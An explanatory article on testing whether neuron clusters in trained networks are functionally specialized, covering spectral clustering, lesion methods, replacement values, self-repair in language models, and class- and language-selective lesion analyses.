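# Lesion and feature-coherence tests of whether neuron clusters are functionally specialized

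## Neuron clusters and what it means for one to have its own function

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, such as sorting photographs by what they show, but nobody assigns jobs to individual neurons. Researchers who want to understand the trained network therefore look for parts in it. One method is to treat the network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and use an algorithm to group the neurons into clusters with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. These clusters reflect how the neurons are connected, so a cluster may not have a function of its own. Two kinds of test examine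 whether it does. Lesion tests disable a cluster and record what gets worse. Feature-coherence tests check whether its neurons respond to the same things in the input.

Much of this work comes from six researchers affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The first paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), examined small image classifiers that had lost 90% of their weights in a final phase of training. It defined a "module" purely by strong internal and weak external connections, so a module did not need to have a function. The paper said that functional significance "remains to be shown" and made a first, exploratory attempt to test it with lesions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) replaced that paper with a broader study of structure alone, adding convolutional networks, the standard design for images.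 Functional tests followed the same year in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which proposed automated measures of what clusters do. A 2022 workshop poster by Casper, Hod and colleagues, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, combined the structural and functional analyses into one procedure.

The terminology is still not quite settled. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, described how to define and measure modularity as an open problem. It helps to distinguish clusterability, a property of the graph, from functional specialization, the degree to which a set of neurons performs one sub-task that other sets do not.

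### A trained network as a graph

In the simplest kind of network, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, each input pixel, neuron and output becomes a point in the graph. The line between two points, called an edge, has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight that links them, so weights of −3 and 3 both give an edge of strength 3. Edges run only between adjacent layers, because only adjacent layers exchange signals directly.

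In a convolutional network, each layer consists of channels, and each channel counts as one neuron. A channel slides a small filter across the whole image. Filan and colleagues set the edge between two channels to the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that connects them. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

This kind of graph depends only on the network's weights. Hod and colleagues also build a second kind from the network's responses to a set of images. The edge weight between two neurons is the squared Spearman rank correlation of their activations across those images. Ranks work better than raw values here because the relationship between two neurons may not be linear. The second graph is denser because its edges are not limited to neurons in adjacent layers.

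Both constructions discard the sign of a relationship. Two neurons with a correlation of −0.8 get the same edge weight, 0.64, as two with a correlation of 0.8. The graph therefore doesn't distinguish a neuron that excites its neighbor from one that suppresses it, although the two may play opposite parts in the computation.

### Sorting the graph into clusters

A good division of the graph should cut through little edge strength. Taken alone, that rule works badly. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains, the cheapest cut often just separates one weakly attached point from everything else. The usual remedy is the normalized cut, or n-cut, which divides the strength of the severed edges by the total strength attached to each cluster:

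n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Here X₁ to Xₖ are the clusters and W(X, rest) is the summed strength of the edges that leave cluster X. The volume vol(X) is the sum of the degrees of its neurons, where a neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. A low n-cut means well-separated clusters of roughly balanced volume. (Hod and colleagues, like von Luxburg, put a factor of ½ in front; the 2020 and 2021 structural papers do not. The ranking of divisions is the same either way.)

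A six-neuron example shows how minimizing the n-cut differs from minimizing the total strength of the severed edges. A1 and B1 are in the first layer, A2 and B2 in the second, and A3 and B3 in the third. The edges are A1–A2 with strength 5, A2–A3 with 5, B1–B2 with 5, B2–B3 with 2, A1–B2 with 2 and B1–A2 with 1. Splitting off B3 alone severs a strength of 2, the minimum for any split, while separating the A neurons from the B neurons severs 3. But the n-cut for splitting off B3 is 2/2 + 2/38, or about 1.05, while for separating A from B it is 3/23 + 3/17, or about 0.31, the lowest value of any two-way split.

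*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* explains the n-cut in terms of a probability. Suppose we pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it, with stronger edges more likely to be picked. The chance that this edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k, or about 15% in the example.

With six neurons one can try every split. With thousands one cannot, and finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. For two clusters, it gives each neuron i a number fᵢ and keeps the sum of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all pairs as small as possible, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between i and j. Strongly connected neurons then end up with similar numbers. Giving every neuron the same number would make the sum zero, so the method rules that out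 by requiring the average, weighted by degree, to be zero and by fixing the overall spread. Linear algebra supplies the solution directly, as an eigenvector of a matrix built from the edges. For the six neurons it looks like this, up to an arbitrary scale:

| Neuron | Layer | Degree | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 7 | 0.41 |
| A2 | 2 | 11 | 0.82 |
| A3 | 3 | 5 | 1.11 |
| B1 | 1 | 6 | −0.95 |
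| B2 | 2 | 9 | −1.00 |
| B3 | 3 | 2 | −1.36 |

The A neurons get positive values and the B neurons negative ones. To find k clusters, the method computes k eigenvectors, which give each neuron k coordinates. A standard procedure called k-means then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12, while Hod and colleagues use 16 for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The shortcut is also not guaranteed to find a good division. Von Luxburg gives the example of a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing, where a closely related version of the method always cuts lengthwise through many rungs, although a crosswise cut would sever only two edges. So when a cluster fails a functional test, the network may still have better clusters that the method missed.

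### From clusters to subclusters

A cluster drawn from the whole network usually spans several layers. Most of the image-classifier tests examine its subclusters rather than the whole cluster. Each subcluster is the part of the cluster in one layer.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives two reasons for testing subclusters (the neurons of a cluster that lie in one layer) instead of whole clusters. A whole cluster is so large that disabling it would do serious damage whichever neurons it contained, so the damage would reveal little about the grouping. Early and late layers also learn different kinds of representation, so a set that mixes them is hard to compare with anything. A subcluster can be compared with the same number of other neurons from its layer. One of the networks in Hod and colleagues has four hidden layers (those between input and output) of 256 neurons each.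 If 16 clusters were spread evenly over it, each subcluster would hold 16 neurons.

In a graph made from weights, neurons in the same layer share no edges, so a subcluster, the part of a cluster that lies in one layer, has no internal connections. Its members share partners in the layers before and after. The test therefore applies to a group of neurons that lacks the tight connections of the full cluster.

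### Strong connection without a separate function

Suppose we remove the two cross-links from the six-neuron example, give the A and B chains identical weights, and feed both the same input. The n-cut of A against B is now zero, the best possible score, but the two chains compute the same thing. If the network's answer depends only on whether the sum of A3 and B3 is positive, removing either chain leaves every answer unchanged, so neither cluster has a function of its own.

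The graph can also change while the function stays fixed. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and otherwise output zero. Filan (2024) notes in his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, that we can multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the sum) by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing what the network computes. In the original example, suppose we divide A2's incoming weights and bias by 5 and multiply its outgoing weight by 5. The edge A1–A2 falls to 1, B1–A2 falls to 0.2, and A2–A3 rises to 25. The old split between A and B now has an n-cut of 0.18, while splitting A2 and A3 from the other four neurons gives an n-cut of 0.09. A1 has changed clusters, although the network still gives the same output for every input.

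This matters when researchers train networks to be clusterable, because training could lower the n-cut by rescaling alone. Filan prevents this by resetting each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after every training step, which ordinary training does not do.

### Three conditions and two proxies

If wiring does not settle the matter, a definition of function has to. Hod and colleagues call a network modular to the extent that parts of it can be represented as "performing some comprehensible subtask relevant to the overall task". Checking this directly would require a person to study every cluster, which is too slow for large networks. They therefore describe an ideal case and ask what one could measure if a network came close to it. The ideal network contains sets of neurons that perform sub-tasks under three conditions:

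- Each sub-task is necessary for high performance on the overall task.
- Only one set carries out each sub-task.
- Each set carries out only one sub-task.

A task that Filan and colleagues designed to encourage parallel processing illustrates the conditions. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the correct label is the last digit of their sum. In an ideal network, one set of neurons would read the left digit, another would read the right digit, and a third would add them. Reading the left digit is necessary because without it all ten answers remain about equally likely.

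Removing the set that reads the left digit must lower performance, because the sub-task is necessary and no other set performs it. The first proxy, importance, is based on this reasoning and measures how much overall performance falls when a set of neurons is disabled. The reasoning requires both of the first two conditions, since removal might do no harm if the network could manage without the sub-task or if a second set also performed it.

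The condition that each set has only one sub-task leads to the second proxy, coherence, which is how consistently the neurons of a set are associated with the same features or classes. Researchers often understand neurons as detectors of features, which are particular patterns in the input. If a set only reads the left digit, its neurons should react to patterns in the left half of the image and not to those in the right.

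In the ideal network, specialized sets of neurons would be important and coherent, but a set can have either property without being specialized. A set could be important because it serves every sub-task at once. For example, removing neurons that adjust contrast before either digit is read would ruin the sums, even though those neurons aren't specific to either digit. Low importance doesn't rule out specialization either, since a specialized set can be removed without harm if the network has a backup elsewhere. Coherence is also inconclusive, because neurons that all respond to the left half may share that response with many neurons outside the set, or later layers may not use what they detect.

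Measuring both proxies narrows the possibilities but does not settle whether a cluster has its own function. Hod and colleagues raise the case of redundant neurons, which have similar weights and responses, so a clustering algorithm is likely to group them. Such a group would be coherent, and perhaps important, but would do nothing more complex than one of its members does. Hod and colleagues therefore present the two measures as a way to screen for sets of neurons that deserve closer study. Neither measure identifies a set's sub-task or describes how it works with other sets.

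## Removing a cluster: how a lesion is made and what it measures

Neuroscientists study brains by disrupting parts of them, and lesion tests do the same to a trained network. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues lesioned single neurons in image classifiers, and the cluster studies apply the method to whole sets. In the version that Hod and colleagues use, a lesion has four steps:

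1. Choose the set of neurons, c, usually one subcluster. Hod and colleagues skip subclusters that consist of a single neuron or fill their whole layer.
2. Set every weight into or out of those neurons to zero, and leave all other weights as they were.
3. Run the altered network on test images that played no part in training or clustering.
4. Subtract the new accuracy from the old one.

The result is the importance of the set:

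importance of c = Acc(θ) − Acc(M(θ, c))

Here θ is all the network's weights, M(θ, c) is the same weights after step 2, and Acc is the share of test images the network labels correctly. If the intact network gets 9,800 of 10,000 images right and the lesioned one gets 9,500, the importance of the set is 0.03. A negative value means the network did better without the set. Whether 0.03 is large depends on the importance of random sets of the same size from the same layer.

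The lesion test is meant to measure whether this particular network uses the removed neurons, so researchers do not retrain it afterward. Retraining would let the remaining neurons learn to do what the removed ones did, and the test would then measure whether the task requires the removed neurons.

### What replaces the missing output

Cutting a neuron's outgoing weights affects later layers the same way as setting its output to zero for every image, but zero is not a neutral value for most neurons.

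Suppose a neuron's output has a mean of 5 and always stays between 4.9 and 5.1. The next layer doubles this output, adds a signal x from elsewhere and subtracts 10, and the network answers "yes" if the result is positive. The correct answer is "yes" for half the images, where x lies between 1 and 3, and "no" for the rest, where x lies between −3 and −1. Doubling the neuron's output and subtracting 10 always gives a value within 0.2 of zero, so the sign of x determines the answer and the network is always right. If we set the neuron to zero, the result becomes x − 10, which is always negative, so every answer is "no" and accuracy falls to 50%. If we set the neuron to its mean, the result is x and accuracy stays at 100%.

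The same neuron appears essential when its activation is set to zero but unimportant when its activation is replaced with its mean. Zeroing correctly shows that the next layer relies on receiving a 5. But the neuron carries almost no information about the image, so it can't be performing a sub-task on it, and mean replacement is therefore the better test for studying specialization.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement value does damage: deletion, which removes what the neuron's output conveyed about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 when a picture contains a wheel and 0 when it does not. If we replace its output with the value from another, randomly chosen image, the later layers may receive the signal for a wheel when the picture shows a cat. The mean, perhaps 5, matches neither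 state, and the later layers may never have received it in training. Some of the damage then comes from the false signal rather than the loss of the neuron.

As a remedy, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the lesioned model's predictions closest to those of the intact one. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. Any extra damage under another method must therefore come from spoofing.

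They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model. Each test sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The lesions removed attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and whole blocks of ordinary neurons. The last column below shows, for the median component, the damage under the optimized constant divided by the damage under each method.

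| Replacement | Accuracy in the example of the neuron near 5 | Optimized damage as a share of this method's damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 11.1% |
| Value from another input | 100% | 17.7% |
| Mean | 100% | 33.0% |
| Optimized constant | 100% | 100% |

By this measure, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component of GPT-2-small is spoofing. The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson's reference was a replacement taken from a nearly identical sentence with different names, which disturbs little besides the names. The ranking under optimized constants correlated at 0.907 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. However, the optimized constant requires a separate search for every set, and some neurons may have no neutral value.

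Researchers have not agreed on a standard replacement value since. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with means. In image classifiers, the clearest evidence that the replacement value matters comes from deleting pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 methods for finding the pixels that matter to a ResNet50, a standard image classifier. It ranked the methods by deleting the pixels each one picked and measuring the effect, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced those pixels.

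Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the values usually substituted for a neuron's output on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false version of it and look at a neuron that responds differently to the two. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal output for the given statement, −1 is its output for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose the neuron outputs 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so the halfway point is 4. Zeroing the neuron on both statements then makes two opposite interventions. On the true statement the dose is −2, which goes well past the value for "false", while on the false statement it is +2, which strengthens the signal that the lesion should have removed.

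The cluster studies set weights to zero, and two things reduce the resulting distortion without removing it. First, Hod and colleagues trained their mid-sized image classifiers with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, so the networks learn to cope with zeros. Li and Janson expect zeroing to be more accurate in such networks, but they also expect dropout to spread the same work over more neurons, which makes specialization harder to find. Second, the random groups are zeroed in the same way as the subclusters. This cancels the distortion only if both contain neurons with similar average outputs, and an algorithm that groups neurons by strong weights may favor neurons with large average outputs.

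### Accuracy, loss and KL divergence

Accuracy registers a lesion only when the network's top answer changes. Loss, the quantity that training minimizes, also registers a fall in confidence. In classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. KL divergence ignores the label and compares the whole prediction before the lesion, p, with the prediction after it, q:

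KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The table shows how the three react to a picture of a cat under three possible lesions.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Top answer correct | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | yes | 0.11 | 0 |
| Lesion A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Lesion B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | yes | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Lesion C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | no | 0.80 | 0.46 |

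Lesions A and C do nearly the same harm as measured by loss and KL divergence, but only C reduces accuracy. Lesion B changes only how the network divides probability between the wrong answers, which affects KL divergence but not loss or accuracy.

KL divergence measures how much a lesion changes the network's output, whether or not the change is harmful. If the intact network mistakes a cat for a dog and the lesion corrects the mistake, accuracy rises while KL divergence is still positive. Li and Janson prefer to score a lesioned model against the intact model's own predictions because they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Hod and colleagues define a sub-task by its contribution to high performance, so accuracy on the true labels suits their purpose. But accuracy can miss a cluster whose removal makes the network less confident without changing many of its answers.

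### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

Importance measures whether a set of neurons is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the output. A set is sufficient if keeping it while removing its neighbors preserves the output.

A specialized set of neurons is often necessary for a task but not sufficient. In a network that adds two handwritten digits, the neurons that process the left digit are necessary, but removing only the neurons that process the right digit also reduces accuracy to chance.

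A cluster can be sufficient without being necessary when the network contains a duplicate of it, as with the A and B chains once they have identical weights and the same input. Either chain is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. The importance formula therefore assigns zero to each, although together they perform the whole computation.

Research on language models often tests sufficiency by looking for a "circuit", a small part of the model that preserves performance on one task when researchers disable everything else. This is a much larger lesion than removing a small cluster. To test whether 16 neurons in a layer of 256 are sufficient, researchers must replace the outputs of the other 240, and errors in the replacement values can add up. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimized constants may also activate a route that the intact model did not use. They think a model is unlikely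 to have many such routes for a complex task, because duplicates waste capacity.

### Losses that other parts of the network hide

GPT-2-small has backup attention heads for the recipient task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads that normally supply the correct name. The model's score for the correct name exceeds its score for the other name by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A researcher who removed only the first three would conclude that they matter little.

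Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore lesion each candidate twice, once with the primary heads in place and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score based only on the intact model was 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. The same idea can be applied to clusters by lesioning them in pairs. Testing all 496 pairs in a network with 32 clusters is feasible, but larger combinations soon become too numerous to test.

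The effect also appears in a larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other statements, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top-ranked next word. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and certain late blocks of neurons, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so this compensation does not require training in which neurons are randomly removed. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a small lesion effect as proof that a component is unimportant, and suggest that models may compensate more for the loss of more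 important components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured this by subtracting the actual drop in the correct next word's score from the drop expected from the head's direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from word to word, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

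Perhaps 30% of this repair came from a routine scaling step, in which the model divides its internal signals by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head, on the words where it contributed most. Amplification occurred on 100% of those words when they set the head's output to zero, 98.75% when they replaced it with its mean, and 90.66% when they replaced it with a value from other text. The replacement value therefore affects how much of the damage the model appears to repair.

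Researchers disagree about what the compensating parts do before the lesion. Gong and colleagues describe backups that become active when the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation is in place all along. They describe a later neuron that subtracts an amount proportional to the earlier neuron's signal, so the subtraction disappears when the signal does. They varied the dose in steps in four language models judging whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, 52 of them against the signal and 16 with it. A component that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat and then risen. In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the recipient task also responded proportionally, all against the signal. This is good evidence against a simple on-switch for those components. But the proportions among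 the 81 may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsity.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) add some support for constant opposition in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven language model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had just contributed, even without a lesion. Removing a layer would then also remove the need for the next layer's reversal. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads, so constant opposition cannot explain every case.

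Under both accounts, the drop in performance after a single lesion understates what the set contributed to the intact network. All this evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Most of the image classifiers in the cluster studies have no such running total. Active compensation may be weaker in them, but duplicate neurons can hide a loss in any network.

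### Collapse after the loss of a few neurons

Lesions can also mislead in the other direction, when a tiny set of neurons is important for everything. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core in Large Vision-Language Models*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) examined two models that describe pictures in words. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly the neurons respond, and for one model they also factored in how sensitive the loss is to each neuron. They then disabled neurons from the top of the list until the output became meaningless.

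LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed when five neurons were disabled at one location in its language component, or four at another. These were the same neurons for all ten object categories tested, from dogs to pencil boxes. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the words in a text, increased more than 2,000-fold. The model also failed on prompts without a picture. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

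The importance formula would rank those four or five neurons near the top. But every category failed together, so the result doesn't suggest that they perform a sub-task of their own. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons only by the size of their output, which favors neurons that later layers may depend on as a constant, like the one that always outputs about 5. Replacing the neurons' outputs with their means would show whether they carry information or only keep the later layers in their working range.

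A model's fragility also depends on its design. The other model, InstructBLIP, has about 7 billion weights, as LLaVA does, but it collapsed only when at least 1,000 neurons were disabled, or more than 10,000 for pictures of trains. These counts may be larger than necessary, because the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest set. Damage to the parts that process images had a narrower effect. LLaVA stopped correctly identifying what the pictures showed only after Lu and colleagues disabled 17–30% of the neurons in its image encoder, and its perplexity then rose at most about fourfold.

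## Which classes or tasks suffer: reading a lesion for specialization

The importance of a set of neurons is a single number, so it can't distinguish a set that serves one class from a set that serves them all. To see the difference, researchers measure the damage separately for each class or task and arrange the results in a table. Each row is a lesioned set, each column is a class or task, and each entry is a drop in performance:

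Δ(c, i) = accuracy on class i before the lesion of c − accuracy on class i after it

Each row shows how much each class loses without one set, and each column shows which sets one class depends on. If the test has the same number of images per class, the average of a row equals the importance of that set.

### The class range

Hod and colleagues summarize each row by its class range, the largest drop minus the smallest. They treat a large range as a sign of coherence, because neurons that matter much more for some classes than others may work together to label those classes. The table gives the drops in percentage points for four imaginary lesions of a three-class network.

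| Lesion | Cats | Dogs | Trucks | Average drop | Class range | Range divided by total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33.3 | 10 | 0.1 |

The class range separates lesions A and B, which have the same average drop. But it understates the selectivity of lesion C, which harms only cats and is therefore perfectly selective, yet has a range of just 2. Lesion D harms every class severely and has a range five times as large. The class range therefore depends on both how selective a lesion is and how much damage it does.

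Dividing the range by the total drop reverses the order of C and D. Lesion C scores 1, the same as B, and D scores only 0.1. But the ratio is unreliable when the total drop is small. With 100 test images per class, the entire effect of lesion C is two more misclassified cats. If the network also happened to classify two more dogs correctly, the total drop would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The ratio makes sense only for lesions that do clearly measurable damage.

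Both measures also depend only on the two extremes. In a ten-class network, a lesion that lowers accuracy by 30 points on just one class has the same class range as a lesion that lowers it by 30 points on each of nine classes, although the full row shows the difference.

A large range can even come from a network that has stopped working. Suppose a network gets 80% of cats, dogs and trucks right, and after a lesion it answers "cat" for every image. Accuracy on cats rises to 100%, while accuracy on dogs and trucks falls to zero. The drops are −20, 80 and 80 points, so the range is 100 points. The network can no longer tell any of the three classes apart, but someone looking only at the drops could conclude that the removed neurons recognized dogs and trucks. Checking which wrong answers the network gives would reveal this.

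### Differences between classes that arise by chance

The class range depends only on the two most extreme classes, so random variation always pushes it up. Suppose a network labels every image correctly, and an unselective lesion then gives each image a 10% chance of a wrong label, whatever its class. On a test with ten classes of 1,000 images each, the class range would still average about 3 points. On ImageNet's standard validation set, which has 1,000 classes of 50 images each, it would average about 26 points, because by chance a few classes would have 12 or more mislabeled images and a few would have none.

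The ranges of random groups contain the same kind of noise, so comparing subclusters with random groups removes part of the problem. But the noise grows with the damage. If the chance of a wrong label were 1% instead of 10%, the average range on ImageNet would be about 8 points. An important set would therefore tend to have a larger range than an unimportant one even if neither were selective. (In Hod and colleagues' main experiments, the subclusters nevertheless had smaller ranges than random groups on average.)

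A simple remedy is to split the test images in two, use one half to identify the most and least damaged classes, and measure the difference in damage between those classes on the other half. If a lesion harms all classes equally, this difference averages zero.

### Single and double dissociation

With two tasks and two lesions, the damage table has only four entries. Here is an imaginary network that recognizes both faces and objects, with drops again in percentage points:

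| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 40 | 2 |
| Lesion B | 3 | 35 |

Lesion A alone gives a single dissociation, since it harms one task and spares the other. This is weak evidence that the removed neurons specialize in faces, because telling two faces apart may require finer detail than telling a chair from a car. Many kinds of damage would then affect faces first.

Lesion B rules out the explanation that faces are merely more fragile. If they were, a lesion that lowers performance on objects by 35 points should lower performance on faces at least as much. The two rows together form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long used to infer separate functions from patients with different brain injuries. It shows that the two sets contribute differently to the two tasks. The tasks may still share a great deal, such as early layers that detect edges.

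### Lesions of groups chosen for their activity or task relevance

Some of the clearest dissociations come from groups of neurons that researchers chose by their activity or their relevance to a task. None of the studies below chose its groups by the neurons' connections, so they can show that a network contains specialized groups but not that clustering its graph would find them.

Yang and colleagues (2019) studied recurrent networks, in which neurons send signals back to one another and can therefore hold information over time. Each network had 256 recurrent neurons and learned 20 tasks modeled on animal experiments. Some tasks required responding toward a stimulus or in the opposite direction, and others required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. For each neuron and task, they calculated the variance of the neuron's activity across the task's conditions. They then scaled each neuron's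 variances so that the largest was 1 and used k-means to group neurons with similar profiles across the tasks. This gave about 15 clusters in the network they analyzed most closely.

They then cut each cluster's outgoing connections and tested all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialized for the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Two others each served decisions about a different input channel. Another took part in comparing stimuli, both when they were shown together and when they were separated by a delay. The clusters therefore matched processes that several tasks share rather than individual tasks.

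Such clusters did not always form. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the number of clusters depended mainly on the neurons' activation function. More than 80% of the networks whose neurons had no upper limit on their output formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with an upper limit formed only two, the minimum the clustering procedure allowed.

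A damage table can also show whether a cluster is sufficient for a task. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* examined a 256-neuron network that communicates in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. The top half of its table gives the error on each task after one cluster is removed, and the bottom half gives the error when only that cluster remains active. Some clusters played quite different roles in the same task depending on which of the two input channels carried the stimulus, a difference that averaging over the channels would have hidden.

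In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns to recognize both faces and objects separates the two tasks. Networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly on objects. In a network trained on both, they ranked the filters in each layer by how much removing them raised the loss on each task. They then lesioned the filters that mattered most for one task and compared the damage to both. The network had formed largely separate systems for faces and objects without being designed to. The separation was incomplete. According to *An optimized solution for face recognition* from MIT News, the early stages do general visual processing and only the final stages depend on components dedicated to faces.

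### Language neurons and culture neurons

Researchers now run similar tests on language models, with human languages as the columns of the table. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that are necessary for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They estimated each neuron's contribution by working backward from the model's output. They then chose neurons whose contributions in one language were mostly ordinary but occasionally extreme, as measured by a statistic called kurtosis. The method could miss a neuron that contributes heavily but steadily to every Chinese sentence, because its kurtosis would be low.

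Le and Li set the outputs of the chosen neurons to zero and scored each set with a measure they call LangSpec-F1. It combines two quantities:

precision = target drop / (target drop + largest drop in another language)

recall = target drop / original score in the target language

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Including recall prevents tiny lesions from scoring high on precision alone. In the three-class example, lesion C has a precision of 1, but with an original accuracy of 80% its recall is only 0.025, so its score is about 0.05.

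The table gives the drops on multiple-choice tests in percentage points, calculated from Le and Li's results. The random set in the last row is their control for Chinese.

| Lesioned set | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.333 |
| Chosen for Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.078 |
| Chosen for Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.475 |
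| Random | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.153 |

Lesioning the neurons that Le and Li's method chose for Chinese did more than twice as much damage to Vietnamese as to Chinese, and those neurons scored about half as high as the random set. This contradicts Le and Li's statement that their method consistently scores higher than random selection.

The Vietnamese result is the strongest, but the lesion also hurt other languages. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. After the lesion, the model's score in Vietnamese fell from 37.2% to 22.3%, eliminating its advantage over guessing. The model also lost about half of its advantage over guessing in English and two-thirds in Chinese. This is consistent with Le and Li's description of these neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

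LangSpec-F1 also depends on the scale. When another model graded answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, the English set scored 0.534, the highest for the original model, and a random set of the same size scored 0.441. Lesioning the English set lowered the English grade from 3.23 to 1.64 and the Chinese grade from 2.37 to 1.24, nearly half in each case. English appeared to suffer more because it started higher and LangSpec-F1 compares absolute drops.

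Le and Li also lesioned the same neurons in the chat version of the model, which had undergone further training. Lesioning the Vietnamese set lowered performance by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. This is better evidence of selectivity than the result in the original model, because the damage to the other languages was much smaller and they had not used the chat model to choose the neurons.

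As a comparison, Le and Li selected neurons only by how often they are active, choosing those active mainly in one language. Removing them changed accuracy by little more than one point, and removing the neurons chosen for Vietnamese raised Vietnamese accuracy.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the same approach to look for neurons specific to a culture. They collected text from six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers about values, and stories. They estimated how often each neuron is active on text from each culture, scaled the neuron's six frequencies to sum to 1, and calculated their entropy. Entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly for one culture, so they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

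Removing one culture's neurons raised the model's perplexity mainly on text from that culture. Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. These results varied little across four models. One was the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the model family in which Le and Li saw almost no change in accuracy after removing neurons chosen by activity. The different measures may explain part of this contrast, since perplexity can rise when a model becomes less confident, even if its accuracy stays the same.

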